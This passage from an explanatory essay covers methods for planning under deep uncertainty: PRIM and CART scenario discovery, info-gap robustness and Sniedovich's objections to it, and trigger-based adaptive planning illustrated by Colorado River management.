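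Lempert, Bryant and Steven Bankes had compared the two methods in a 2008 RAND working paper, *Comparing Algorithms for Scenario Discovery*. They used artificial data with known failure regions in simple shapes, such as intersecting barrels, first with three factors and then with ten. Neither method was better overall. PRIM sometimes restricted too many factors or put separate regions into one box, though an analyst could correct this. CART tended to produce too many boxes to interpret, some of them lopsided.

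ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, repeated the exercise with harder shapes and blurred edges. They also included a newer kind of tree that can split the data along slanted lines. Each method had 10,000 points to work with.

| | Tilted rectangle | Barbell |
|---|---|---|
| PRIM | coverage 79%, density 80%, 1 box | coverage 68%, density 93%, 2 boxes |
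| CART | coverage 70%, density 86%, 3 boxes | coverage 77%, density 90%, 4 boxes |
| Slanted tree | coverage 80%, density 84%, 2 regions | coverage 88%, density 79%, 1 region |

The slanted tree failed to find the four straight lines that define a tilted rectangle, even though it should have done best on that shape. Its single region for the barbell needed four inequalities, each involving both factors. Ter Horst and colleagues concluded that PRIM is still the method of choice, mostly because its results are easier to explain and the analyst can choose among them.

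### Where boxes mislead

The tilted rectangle represents a common situation in policy, in which one factor can make up for another. The renewable-energy tree may show the same pattern. Its main failure box begins at a backstop price of $148 when demand is least flexible, and the next box begins at $171 when demand is somewhat more flexible. The true boundary probably slopes, so that the more drivers cut back, the more expensive biomass can get before the policy fails. A box with square corners will include some safe futures near such a boundary and leave out some dangerous ones.

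Analysts can rotate the axes before running PRIM, using principal component analysis to find the combinations of factors along which the data vary most. The box then fits better, but its edges are limits on weighted sums of factors, such as 0.6 times one factor minus 0.4 times another. A minister will find such a sum harder to monitor than a single factor like the price of biomass. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to such methods, also describes a constrained version that limits the rotation to keep the result easier to read.

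Correlated factors cause a different problem, because Latin hypercube sampling normally varies each factor independently. About 11% of the renewable-energy runs landed in the failure box, but if a shortage of cheap biomass also tends to push up the price of the rest, real futures would land there more often. Independent sampling can also fill a box with combinations that could never occur. Sampling correlated factors together avoids both errors but makes it harder to tell which factor causes the failures, because the algorithm may restrict one that is only correlated with the cause.

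When failures have several unrelated causes, a single box may also cover the safe cases between them. Removing the first box and searching again helps, as it did with the two ends of the barbell, but the search can stop too early. In the renewable-energy data, the second search failed, yet the tree places ten of the remaining 21 failures in a single group of 44 runs with inflexible demand, a low biofuel yield and a backstop price below $148. The failure rate in this group is 23%, about twice the average for all 882 runs. The whole group lies outside the PRIM box, so the box should not be taken to mean that the policy is safe whenever the backstop price is below $150.

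With too few runs, PRIM can produce conditions that are only accidents of the sample. A resampling test checks for this by repeating the search on different subsets of the runs. In ten repetitions on the renewable-energy data, the three main factors appeared every time, the cost of making biofuel nine times, and yield and electricity co-production twice each. The biofuel cost passed this test comfortably but failed the test against chance, which shows the risk of relying on a single test.

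More runs would be better still, but a large model may take hours for each one. In rule extraction, analysts train a fast statistical model to imitate the slow one, use it to label many more futures, and search those for boxes. Any errors in the fast model carry over into the box, so it makes sense to check a few points near the box's edges with the original model.

Some difficulties come more from the search than from the data. Kwakkel (2018), in *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, objects that analysts want density, coverage and simplicity together, but PRIM's search optimizes only density, and analysts must deal with the other two afterwards. The search may therefore miss the best compromises, so he proposes searching for all three at once. Auping (2018), in *Modelling Uncertainty*, reports that PRIM does not work properly on non-linear models,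 which are the most likely to contain sharp thresholds. He adds that models with many uncertain factors can need an unrealistic number of runs.

Few of these repairs have caught on. According to ter Horst and colleagues, the notable exception is the 2016 rule for choosing slices, which spread because it became the default in the most popular software.

### Reading a box when a plan falls short

If the supply of cheap biomass reaches only 600 million tons instead of the 1,000 million a planner hoped for, the box shows that this shortfall alone is usually tolerable. It becomes dangerous when combined with a high backstop price and inflexible demand, much as the Inland Empire's water plan failed only when three things went wrong together. For a plan that will probably be carried out only in part, scenario discovery is most useful for identifying which shortfalls planners can tolerate one at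 a time but not together.

It also suggests where to look for ways to fix the policy. The RAND researchers considered variants of the renewable-energy policy that counted energy savings towards the target, allowed unlimited ethanol from corn, or included a safety valve. Lempert also found that lowering the target could save a great deal of money but would lose some of the benefits. A full test of partial achievement would include the share of renewables actually reached as one more factor in the ensemble. It would also need a different model, since this one covers only 2025 and cannot distinguish a target missed for good from one met three years late.

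A box has sharp edges whether or not the world does. Before PRIM sees any data, the analysts have already reduced each result to a pass or a fail, and this step can make a gradual decline look like a cliff. The invented plans below score very differently as the shortfall grows:

| Shortfall | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the gradual plan | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
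| Score of the cliff-edge plan | 95 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Both plans, threshold of 50 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Gradual plan, threshold of 70 | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Cliff-edge plan, threshold of 70 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |

With a threshold of 50, both plans get identical labels, so PRIM would produce the same box for each. A negotiator reading that box would see no reason to prefer a 60% shortfall to an 80% one, although under the gradual plan it is 20 points better. The negotiator might also think a 40% shortfall is as good as none.

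Changing the threshold to 70 moves the edge of the failure region inwards for the gradual plan but leaves it in place for the other. An edge that moves steadily with the threshold is a sign of graceful degradation, and one that stays in place over a wide range of thresholds, of a cliff edge. Running the search at three or four thresholds takes almost no extra computation, because the model does not have to run again.

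Analysts can also keep more of the information from the start. PRIM was originally designed to find regions where a number is unusually high, so it can work on the cost itself. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen adapted it to handle more than two classes, such as mild, serious and severe failures, but their results were inconclusive and they recommended using several methods side by side. For plans that unfold over years, analysts can group the runs by the shape of their paths before looking for the conditions behind each group. An agreement that erodes slowly may finish with the same score as one that holds for years and then collapses, so analysts would need the paths to tell them apart.

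If analysts always label the worst tenth of runs as failures, they will find failures in any policy, even one whose worst result is tolerable. They should instead base the failure threshold on what the people affected could bear, and state it before anyone sees the boxes.

It is hard to tell from the labels in the renewable-energy study how abruptly the policy's performance worsened. Among runs with moderately inflexible demand (an elasticity between −0.44 and −0.32), none failed at backstop prices below $144, 9% failed between $144 and $171, and 43% failed above that. This rise looks gradual, but the other seven factors were also varying. If the policy's cost jumped at a slightly different price in each future, the failure rate would rise just as smoothly. Finding out would require holding the other factors constant and plotting the policy's cost against the price of biomass to get its degradation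 curve.

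## Info-gap analysis and the dispute over how much it can show

Info-gap analysis measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a plan stops being good enough. It gives planners a curve showing how the plan's performance degrades as all their assumptions fail together. The method is attractive under deep uncertainty because it requires neither probabilities nor a known worst case, but its harshest critic thinks nobody should use it under those conditions.

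Yakov Ben-Haim, a professor of mechanical engineering at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap analysis. According to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, it grew out of work on mechanical reliability and became a general theory of decisions in his 2001 and 2006 books. Researchers have since applied it to conservation, economics, medicine and homeland security. An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide responsibly.

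### How wrong can the estimate be?

Ben-Haim (2019) uses an electric switch to explain the method in *Info-Gap Decision Theory*. A force *F* pushes against a part with stiffness *K* and moves it a distance *F*/*K*. The engineers need the part to move at least a minimum distance. They have a best estimate of the stiffness, *K̃*, and a rough idea of the usual error, *s*, but the parts vary in manufacture and nobody knows how large the error could be.

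The engineers describe this uncertainty with a family of sets, one for each value of the horizon of uncertainty *h*:

*U*(*h*) = all positive values of *K* within *h* × *s* of *K̃*

At *h* = 0 the set contains only the best estimate. As *h* grows, each new set contains all the sets for smaller values of *h*. There is no largest *h*, because the engineers do not claim to know a worst case.

Suppose the force is 1 and *K̃* and *s* are both 1/3. On the best estimate, the part moves a distance of 3. At *h* = 0.5, the stiffness could be anything from 1/6 to 1/2, and the stiffest part in that range moves only 2. If the engineers need a movement of 2, the design's robustness is therefore 0.5, the largest *h* they can tolerate. If they need only 1, the robustness rises to 2.

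The general formula is

*ĥ*(*q*, *r*c) = max { *h* ≥ 0 : min over *u* in *U*(*h*) of *r*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r*c }

Here *r*(*q*, *u*) is the result of strategy *q* when the uncertain quantities have the values *u*, and *r*c is the satisficing threshold. For each *h*, the analyst finds the worst result anywhere in the set. The robustness *ĥ* is the largest *h* at which this worst result still meets the threshold. For the switch, the worst case is always the stiffest part, so the formula reduces to

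*ĥ* = (*F*/*r*c − *K̃*) / *s*

or zero if this is negative.

Ben-Haim draws two results from the formula. The first is that robustness falls as the requirement rises, because a plan can miss a demanding requirement in more ways. The second is that the slope of the robustness curve shows how much performance the planners have to give up to tolerate a slightly larger error.

The other result is that a best-estimate outcome has no robustness. If the engineers require the predicted movement of 3, any extra stiffness causes a failure. Ben-Haim concludes that it is irresponsible to rank options by their predicted results when the predictions rest on unreliable knowledge.

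He describes both results as true of every info-gap robustness function, but the second doesn't hold when small errors leave the outcome unchanged. In that case the predicted outcome has some robustness. This matters for plans with a cliff edge. The invented cliff-edge plan in the previous section scored 95 at shortfalls of 0, 20 and 40%, so a planner who requires a score of 95 can still tolerate a sizeable shortfall.

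Errors can also be lucky. The opportuneness function is the mirror image of robustness, with the minimum and maximum exchanged:

*β̂*(*q*, *r*w) = min { *h* ≥ 0 : max over *u* in *U*(*h*) of *r*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r*w }

The opportuneness function gives the smallest *h* at which a windfall result, *r*w, becomes possible in at least one case within the set. A small value is good because the best estimate then has to be only slightly wrong, in the right direction, for the windfall to happen. The switch could move a distance of 4 once *h* reaches 0.25. Robustness, by contrast, is about what the planners can guarantee across the whole set.

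### The innovation dilemma

Planners often have to choose between a familiar option and a new one that looks better but is much less certain. Ben-Haim calls this the innovation dilemma. In this example, the switch above is the familiar design. The new design has an estimated stiffness of 1/6, so it should move twice as far, a distance of 6. But its *s* is 1, three times that of the familiar design, because engineers have little experience with it.

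| Required movement | Robustness of familiar design | Robustness of new design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | **0.03** |
| 4 | 0 | **0.08** |
| 3 | 0 | **0.17** |
| 2.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | **0.50** | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | **1.00** | 0.50 |
| 1 | **2.00** | 0.83 |

The two curves cross at 2.4. Engineers who need more than that should choose the new design, and those who need less should keep the familiar one, even though the new design has the better prediction in both cases. Near the crossing point, they can use opportuneness to break the tie. This favors the new design, because a movement of 8 becomes possible at an *h* of 0.04, compared with 0.63 for the familiar one.

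In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim explains the reversal without numbers. There is no reason to gamble on something new if current practice comfortably meets the need, but there is little to lose by changing if it plainly fails. He applies the same qualitative reasoning to two hypothetical ways of supervising nuclear weapons, one relying on today's mostly human controls and the other on automated sensors and artificial intelligence. The automated system promises better safety and operability, but he would expect the present system to be the more robust choice if it already exceeds the requirements by a wide margin.

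The reversal depends heavily on *s*. If the new design's *s* were 1/2 instead of 1, the curves would cross at 1.5. If both designs had the same *s*, the new one would be more robust at every requirement it could meet. For an unfamiliar option, *s* is about the hardest number to estimate, and two engineers who agree on everything else could make opposite choices because one is more wary of unfamiliar options. In the lecture abstract *Info-Gap Theory*, Ben-Haim (2025) still puts the dilemma at the centre of the method and calls its resolution "never unambiguous".

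### A degradation curve for everything at once

Most plans have more than one uncertain quantity. Each quantity has its own best estimate and its own *s*, and increasing *h* widens all the ranges together. The set *U*(*h*) contains every combination of values in which no quantity differs from its best estimate by more than *h* times its *s*.

Ben-Haim, Zetola and Dacso (2012) did this for tuberculosis policy in *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence*. They define robustness as the greatest fractional error in the model's parameters at which a policy is still sure to meet its target. *Supporting Fisheries Management by Means of Complex Models* describes the usual procedure in practice, in which analysts try values increasingly far from the reference values until some combination takes the result below the threshold.

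An invented example shows why it matters that the assumptions move together. Suppose a plan's benefit is 100 multiplied by three factors, each of which should be 100% if all goes well, and the planners need a benefit of at least 70. Any one factor can fall by 30% if the others hold. If all three fall together, the limit is about 11%:

| Fall in each factor | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
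| Benefit if one factor falls | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 |
| Benefit if all three fall | 100 | 86 | 73 | 61 | 51 | 34 |

The bottom row is a degradation curve, with *h* as the shortfall and the worst result in each set as the benefit. Info-gap analysts usually plot the same points with the axes swapped. The curve shows planners whether the plan declines gradually or drops suddenly, which a failure box could not show.

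The values of *s* determine how fast each assumption worsens relative to the others, so the curve depends on a judgment about which assumptions are least reliable. For example, if one of the three factors could fall twice as fast as the other two, the planners would reach their limit when it had fallen by 17% and the others by 8%.

The curve also shows only the score of the worst combination at each distance. It can never rise as the distance grows, and a single bad combination is enough to lower it, however well the plan does in the rest of the set. To learn which assumptions cause a drop, the analysts have to record the worst combination as well as its score.

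### Sniedovich's objections

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. He calls it a "voodoo decision theory", meaning one that lacks sufficient evidence or rests on contradictory assumptions. He restates his two main objections at length in *Review 2-2022*, a critique of Ben-Haim's 2019 account.

Sniedovich argues first that the analysis is local. It begins at the best estimate, moves outwards and stops at the first failure, so it gives no information about anything further away. His *Voodoo Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* compares this to someone who wants to know how a function behaves between −1,000 and 1,000 but checks it only between −1 and 1. Checking near the estimate would be sensible if the estimate were good, but under severe uncertainty it may be little more than a guess. Ben-Haim himself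 writes in his book that info-gap models allow no judgments of likelihood, so an analyst who takes this seriously has no grounds for thinking that the truth is near the estimate.

A simple case shows how this can lead to a bad choice. Suppose an uncertain quantity could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the best estimate is 20. Strategy A works from 10 to 30 and fails everywhere else. Strategy B fails only between 24 and 26. If *h* is the distance from the estimate, A has a robustness of 10 and B has a robustness of 4. An info-gap analyst would prefer A, even though it works over only a fifth of the range and B works over 98% of it.

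Sniedovich adds that the measure is not new. Since at least the 1960s, mathematicians and engineers have used the same quantity, under the name "radius of stability", to describe how large a disturbance a system can take before it becomes unstable. They use it for small disturbances around a known state. In *Fooled by Local Robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) objects to using it to measure robustness against severe uncertainty.

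His second objection is that info-gap analysis is a form of the maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced around 1940. Under this rule, the decision-maker chooses the strategy whose worst result is best. Ben-Haim had presented info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Sniedovich's proof treats *h* as part of the choice. One way to picture it is as a game in which the decision-maker picks a strategy *q* and a horizon *h*, and a hostile Nature then picks the worst *u* in *U*(*h*). The decision-maker scores

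*h* if *r*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r*c, and 0 otherwise

A larger *h* is worth more points but gives Nature more room to cause failure. The best score the decision-maker can guarantee is the robustness of the most robust strategy, so an info-gap analyst and a maximin player choose the same strategy. Opportuneness corresponds to a game in which Nature cooperates.

### The replies, and what survives them

Ben-Haim replied in the same 2012 issue of *Risk Analysis* that analysts use the two rules to answer different questions. A maximin analyst wants to know how bad the worst case is, and so needs some idea of where it lies. An info-gap analyst wants to know how wrong the models can be before the result becomes unacceptable, and needs to know only which results are acceptable.

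Sniedovich's mathematics is right, and it shows that info-gap analysis is not radically new. But Ben-Haim has described a real difference between what info-gap and maximin users have to supply. In the switch example, a maximin engineer who expects errors of up to *h* = 0.1 would choose the new design, whose worst movement is 3.75, compared with 2.73 for the familiar design. One who expects errors of up to *h* = 1 would choose the familiar design, whose worst movement is 1.5, compared with 0.86 for the new one. The choice reverses at *h* = 0.25, the same crossing point as before. An info-gap engineer uses the same pair of curves but starts from the required movement instead of the size of the error. If a government can say what result it needs but not how bad things could get, the info-gap version is easier to use.

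The charge of locality is more serious. Ben-Haim answers that small robustness justifies confidence only near the models, while large robustness justifies it over a wide area, so the theory as a whole is not local. Sniedovich himself accepts, in a review of a policy brief from the London School of Economics, that info-gap sets can be vast. But Ben-Haim leaves the analyst to judge whether a given *h* is large, and it is hard to see how the analyst could do so without some idea of how far the truth might be from the estimate. The method is not supposed to need that information. The reply also does not help with strategies A and B, because an analyst might rightly have little confidence in either of them and still rank them in the wrong order.

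Ben-Haim also argues that a more robust strategy is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. This is true of the switch if overshoots of any given size, measured in units of *s*, are equally likely for both designs. Each design works as long as its stiffness exceeds the estimate by no more than *ĥ* × *s*, so the one with the larger *ĥ* is at least as likely to work, whatever those probabilities are.

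So the engineers don't need a full probability distribution, but they do need to believe that *s* captures the difference in reliability between the two designs. They also need performance to get steadily worse in one direction. Strategies A and B don't meet the second condition, because B works again beyond the range where it fails. The argument is more likely to hold for a plan whose benefit only shrinks as its assumptions fail further.

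Other users of the method have tried to repair it by adding an assumption about likelihood. Sniedovich discusses two such attempts in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). Hall and Harvey, who applied info-gap analysis to flood risk in 2009, assumed that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. In 2010, Hine and Hall assumed that the true value lies in a cluster of unknown size around the estimate. Either assumption would justify starting from the estimate. But Sniedovich notes that neither is part of Ben-Haim's theory, and that an analyst who makes one can no longer claim to avoid judgments about likelihood. A 2009 report for the UK's Environment Agency found it paradoxical to rely on such an assumption when the uncertainty is severe.

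Most outside opinion falls between the two men's positions. Ferson and Tucker, who work on other ways of representing uncertainty, wrote in 2008 that some of Sniedovich's criticism was "unfair and hyperbolic" but that some was "fair and germane", including the link to Wald. Hayes and colleagues, who reviewed the method's use in ecology in 2013, were closer to Sniedovich. They were concerned about its sensitivity to the initial estimate, its local nature, the arbitrary choice of error model and how casually users brought in ideas of plausibility. They advised ecologists against using it by default and asked for reasons why it should work in each case, but they did not tell them to give it up.

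This seems about right. A robustness of *h* means that the plan is good enough as long as no assumption is off by more than *h* times its *s*. Given the model, this is true even if the estimate is poor. It becomes misleading when someone treats it as a measure of safety in general, or uses it to rank plans without checking what happens when the errors are larger.

Info-gap analysis is relatively well suited to plans that may only partly succeed, because some of their shortfalls can be measured from a known starting point. If an agreement's design calls for ten years and full membership, those figures are known exactly, whether or not anyone expects them to be achieved. Sniedovich's complaint about untrustworthy estimates therefore has little force against a robustness curve that starts from the design. It still applies to quantities that no planner sets, such as how the climate will respond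 to emissions, because the uncertainty sets for these are centred on a guess. Even a curve with a secure starting point does not show how likely each shortfall is. A plan that can tolerate a 30% shortfall will probably fail if the shortfall to expect is 50%.

### One climate problem, two methods

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), by Jim Hall, Robert Lempert and colleagues, applied info-gap analysis and robust decision making to the same problem. Hall had used info-gap analysis on flood risk and Lempert had helped to invent robust decision making, so the team included an experienced user of each method.

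The problem was how fast to cut greenhouse gas emissions when the climate might have a threshold. The team used a version of DICE-07, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, that McInerney, Lempert and Keller had modified for their own study. In this version, the large-scale circulation of the North Atlantic collapses, at great economic cost, if atmospheric carbon dioxide passes an unknown level. Decision-makers in the model can learn about the threshold over time. According to Sniedovich, who reviewed the 2011 manuscript, the team compared four strategies over 2,662 futures, each combining values of four uncertain quantities.

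The two methods led to similar but not identical policy recommendations. Hall and colleagues also stressed that both methods represent uncertainty with many plausible futures and favour strategies whose results depend little on which future occurs.

The differences they reported were in the order of the analysis, the treatment of losses and gains, and the handling of imprecise probabilities. They follow from how the methods work:

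- **Order.** An info-gap analyst has to choose a best estimate and a rule for widening the sets before calculating anything. In robust decision making, no future is at the centre, and the search for important conditions comes after the runs.
- **Losses and gains.** Info-gap analysts measure protection against a bad result and the chance of a windfall with two separate functions. Robust decision making often relies on regret, in which a missed gain of ten points counts the same as a loss of ten.
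- **Imprecise probabilities.** Users of robust decision making can leave probabilities until the end, as the RAND sustainability team did. Info-gap analysts can treat a probability as one more estimate that may be wrong. In another of Ben-Haim's examples, engineers put the chance of failure at 0.135% but do not trust their figures for extreme cases. If they can accept 0.2%, they can tolerate an error of about 48% in those figures.

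The agreement between the methods is encouraging but not strong evidence for either. It comes from one problem with four strategies, and both analyses relied on the same model, so any mistake in it would affect both. The threshold did make the problem a harder test than one in which everything changes smoothly.

Sniedovich saw no reason for the manuscript to use a local method, because four strategies and 2,662 futures give only 10,648 results, and it was easy to examine every one. He asked for the results so he could check the analysis, and learned that a computer program described elsewhere had generated them.

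He also pointed to the team's statement that neither method strictly ranks the options as conflicting with Ben-Haim's books, which tell readers to choose the most robust one. The two positions are compatible. Info-gap analysis does rank the options for a single requirement. But when the curves cross, the ranking changes with the requirement, so a government that has not decided what it needs will have several rankings to choose from.

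His point about enumeration is useful beyond this study because later researchers still treat the local and global approaches as alternatives. Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of robust optimization and info-gap methods for water resource management*, chose their two methods primarily for that contrast. Analysts who already have an ensemble can use both approaches. They can sort the futures by distance from the best estimate and record the worst result so far, which traces an approximate info-gap curve with almost no extra computation. They can then continue past the first failure and count how many of the more distant futures also fail. For strategy B, the curve would drop at a distance of 4, and the count would show that almost none of the futures beyond that distance fail.

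## The Colorado River and changing course when assumptions fail

A plan can include rules for changing course, as the Inland Empire agency's did, and such rules matter most when one of the plan's assumptions is already failing. The states that share the Colorado River had assumed for decades that it would supply the water promised to its users. A 1922 compact gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. Together these come to 16.5 million acre-feet a year, slightly more than the river's average natural flow since 1906 of about 16.4 million.

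### What 20,000 futures showed

Nearly 40 million people depend on the Colorado River. In 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation, the river's federal manager, began a joint study with the seven basin states, published as the *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012). Analysts combined several scenarios of future flow, drawn from historical records, ancient climates and climate models, with different levels of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs. This gave them more than 20,000 possible futures up to 2060.

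They concentrated on two kinds of failure. The Lower Basin failed if Lake Mead, the main reservoir, fell below 1,000 feet above sea level. The Upper Basin failed if it sent less than the compact's minimum of 75 million acre-feet downstream over ten years. Scenario discovery linked the Lower Basin's failures to a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year combined with an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. The long-term threshold is less than 9% below the historical average, so a modest decline was enough to put the system at risk.

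The public suggested over 150 remedies. The analysts grouped the more practical ones into four portfolios:

- **A** had the widest range of options.
- **B** favoured dependable sources such as desalination.
- **C** favoured options that do little environmental harm.
- **D** had only the options that B and C shared.

When the analysts introduced everything in Portfolio A as early as possible, the share of years with a failure fell on some measures from over 50% to as little as 5%. They then had the model introduce options only when conditions required them. By 2060 this cost over 25% less per year, and after 2026 it still cut the share of years with a failure by half or more in every category of river use except flood control. Flood risk rose slightly because fuller reservoirs have less room for floodwater.

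Some failures remained. The portfolios made little difference before 2026 because few options could be ready by then. From 2041 to 2060, Portfolio A lowered the risk to Lake Mead under every river flow scenario except the one from climate models. The portfolios also made Upper Basin shortfalls rarer but did less to reduce their typical size, which a count of failures would not show.

Later work at RAND suggested that if the chance of a severe decline in flow reaches about 30%, the study's options will probably not be enough, and the basin will need more drastic changes such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

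### From failure conditions to triggers

A fifty-year average flow is known only once the fifty years are over, so the analysts looked for measurements that reliably came before each failure in the simulations. They used these measurements as signposts and defined triggers, the values that would set off a response.

| Failure | Reservoir trigger | Five-year average flow (million acre-feet) | Warning time |
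|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Basin sends too little downstream | Lake Powell at 3,490 feet | 12.39 | 5 years |
| Lake Mead falls below 1,000 feet | Lake Mead at 1,040 feet | 13.35 | 3 years |
| Lower Basin is short by over 1 million acre-feet in two years | Lake Mead at 1,060 feet | 13.51 | 3 years |
| Upper Basin is short by over 25% | None | None | None |

In the last row, the trigger was the shortage itself. The other warning times were the longest that still gave useful predictions.

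They are short compared with the time the remedies need. Every option on the study's list would take at least five years. Saving water on farms would mostly take 10 to 15 years, and desalination on the Gulf of California 20 to 30. The simulations assumed that preparation began immediately, so many options were ready when a trigger was reached decades later. The Bureau of Reclamation acknowledged that the signposts did not show when to start feasibility studies, permits or construction, and that this work would have to begin well before the triggers.

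A plan to change course can fail if its trigger leaves too little time to act. In an invented example, a reservoir holds 100 units of water, loses 5 a year, and cannot supply its city properly below 40. A recycling plant would stop the decline but takes eight years to design, license and build. Officials decide to start on the plant when the level reaches 60, which is 20 units above the minimum. Four years later the level is down to 40. By the time the plant opens, the level is 20 and the city has had four years of shortage, even though the trigger worked as designed.

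The lowest safe trigger is

failure level + yearly loss × lead time

| Situation | Yearly loss | Lead time | Lowest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 5 | 8 years | 80 |
| Water falls faster | 7 | 8 years | 96 |
| Officials wait two years to be sure of the trend | 5 | 10 years | 90 |
| Design and licences are ready in advance | 5 | 3 years | 55 |

The original trigger of 60 is safe only in the last case. A trigger of 96 is almost the same as building the plant at once. These figures assume that the plant stops the whole loss. If it stops only half, a trigger of 80 leaves the reservoir at 40 when the plant opens, and the level keeps falling. A government setting triggers for an AI agreement would have to do the same calculation, possibly with warning signs that arrive late or that someone has hidden.

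### Dynamic Adaptive Planning

Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, describe two methods that make triggers part of a plan from the beginning. Dynamic Adaptive Planning draws on the older practice of looking for load-bearing assumptions. It has five design steps:

1. **Set the stage.** Planners define their goals, constraints and options, and what would count as success.
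2. **Assemble an initial plan.** They also list the conditions it needs in order to succeed.
3. **Strengthen it now.** They reduce the harm from likely problems, hedge against less certain ones, take advantage of opportunities, and try to influence events in the plan's favour.
4. **Set up monitoring.** They choose signposts and triggers for the remaining uncertainties.
5. **Prepare the responses.** Depending on the trigger, they may defend the plan without altering it, correct it, expand it to use an opportunity, or reassess it completely.

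They then carry out the initial plan and watch the signposts.

The book's example is a simplified plan for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where the airline KLM accounts for more than half of scheduled flights. If KLM moves 25% of its flights elsewhere, the airport tries to attract other airlines. At 50%, it adapts the terminal for passengers who start or end their journeys in Amsterdam instead of changing planes there. At 80%, it reassesses the whole plan. The percentages are only illustrative. A graded response like this is well suited to partial achievement, because a single trigger at 80% would leave the airport without a response to losing half of KLM's flights.

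The airport also prepares a new runway without building it. Several triggers can start construction, including a doubling of demand for flights and crosswinds on more than 50 days a year for two years in a row. Preparing in advance shortens the lead time, as the advance design and licences do in the reservoir example.

### Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways

The other method assumes that every policy has a limited life. A policy reaches its adaptation tipping point when conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets its goal. A sea wall might be adequate until the sea has risen by one metre, whether that takes forty years or a hundred. People who disagree about how fast the climate will change can therefore agree on the tipping point, and use scenarios only to estimate when it will be reached.

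The method has seven steps:

1. Describe the system, the goals and the main uncertainties.
2. Find the conditions in which the present policy stops meeting its goals.
3. List possible replacements and find the tipping point of each.
4. Arrange them into pathways, in which each action takes over before the previous one fails, and compare the pathways' costs, side effects and later choices.
5. Choose what to do first, which options to keep open, and which signposts and triggers to use.
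6. Carry out the first actions, including any that keep later options open.
7. Monitor the signposts, and change or reassess the plan when a trigger fires.

Marchau and colleagues illustrate these steps with the Waas, an imaginary river that is too shallow for shipping on an average of 29 days a year. The goal is to reduce this to about seven. Across 30 climate futures, switching to medium-sized ships stops being enough in 2004, almost immediately. Small-scale dredging is usually enough until after 2100 but could fail as early as 2077. Large-scale dredging and small ships are both enough for the whole century. The preferred plan starts with small-scale dredging, which is cheap and keeps the other options open. If changing to small ships took 15 years, the shipping companies would have to begin by 2062 to be ready by 2077 in the worst future.

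An indirect measurement with a steady trend may give an earlier and more reliable warning than using the goal itself as the signpost. Goals often concern rare extremes, such as floods, and it can take decades of records to see a trend in those.

Both methods have drawbacks. Monitoring may be expensive over long periods, preparations may turn out to be unnecessary, and politicians may not want to commit in advance to unpopular actions.

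### Planning the river after 2026

The 2007 rules for operating the Colorado's main reservoirs were due to expire in 2026. In its draft environmental review of possible replacements, the Bureau of Reclamation did not assign probabilities to possible futures, explaining that scientists expect a drier river but do not agree on how likely any particular future is. The Bureau's *Appendix F. Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes testing how well each alternative meets its goals across a broad range of river flows, and in which flows it is likely to fail. For the final review, analysts ran each alternative through 400 flow sequences, according to an abstract for a RiverWare (2026) users' meeting.

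Conservation groups welcomed the Bureau of Reclamation's draft, the *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), in a joint comment published by Audubon (2026). They called it an important step forward because it did not assume that the river would soon recover. The DEIS found that in the driest futures, even unprecedented cuts in water use might not stabilize the reservoirs.

The states could not agree on who should make the cuts. The Lower Basin wanted all seven states to share mandatory reductions in dry years, according to Native News Online's *Feds release draft long term plans for Colorado River management*. The Upper Basin, which had no mandatory cuts under the existing rules, answered that it already used much less water. Because of this deadlock, the bureau's draft did not name a preferred alternative. In June, Myskow (2026) reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New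 Framework on Colorado River* that the talks were still deadlocked during the river's worst water year on record, and that the bureau would impose a ten-year plan if they failed.

They did fail. In August the federal government adopted a ten-year framework with detailed operating rules for only 2027 and 2028 (U.S. Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). The framework could require the Lower Basin to use up to 3 million acre-feet less each year, although the states can keep negotiating (Wallace, *Colorado River framework weighs major Lower Basin reductions*, 2026). The maximum reduction is 40% of the Lower Basin's share under the compact. Arizona's annual cut grew by 48% to 760,000 acre-feet (ABC15, *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*, 2026). Even before the plan was final, Snider warned that it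 could start a legal fight (*Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*, 2026).

More simulations would not have settled who should use less water. In the 2012 results, Portfolio B did more for the Lower Basin, while Portfolio C did more for the Upper Basin because it included a store of saved water to protect deliveries downstream. Choosing the more robust portfolio therefore required deciding whose failures mattered more. Triggers raise the same problem because someone has to accept the loss when one fires. On the Colorado, the federal government could impose a fallback when the states refused. Two rival countries with an AI agreement would have no government above them to do this.

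### Do the methods change decisions?

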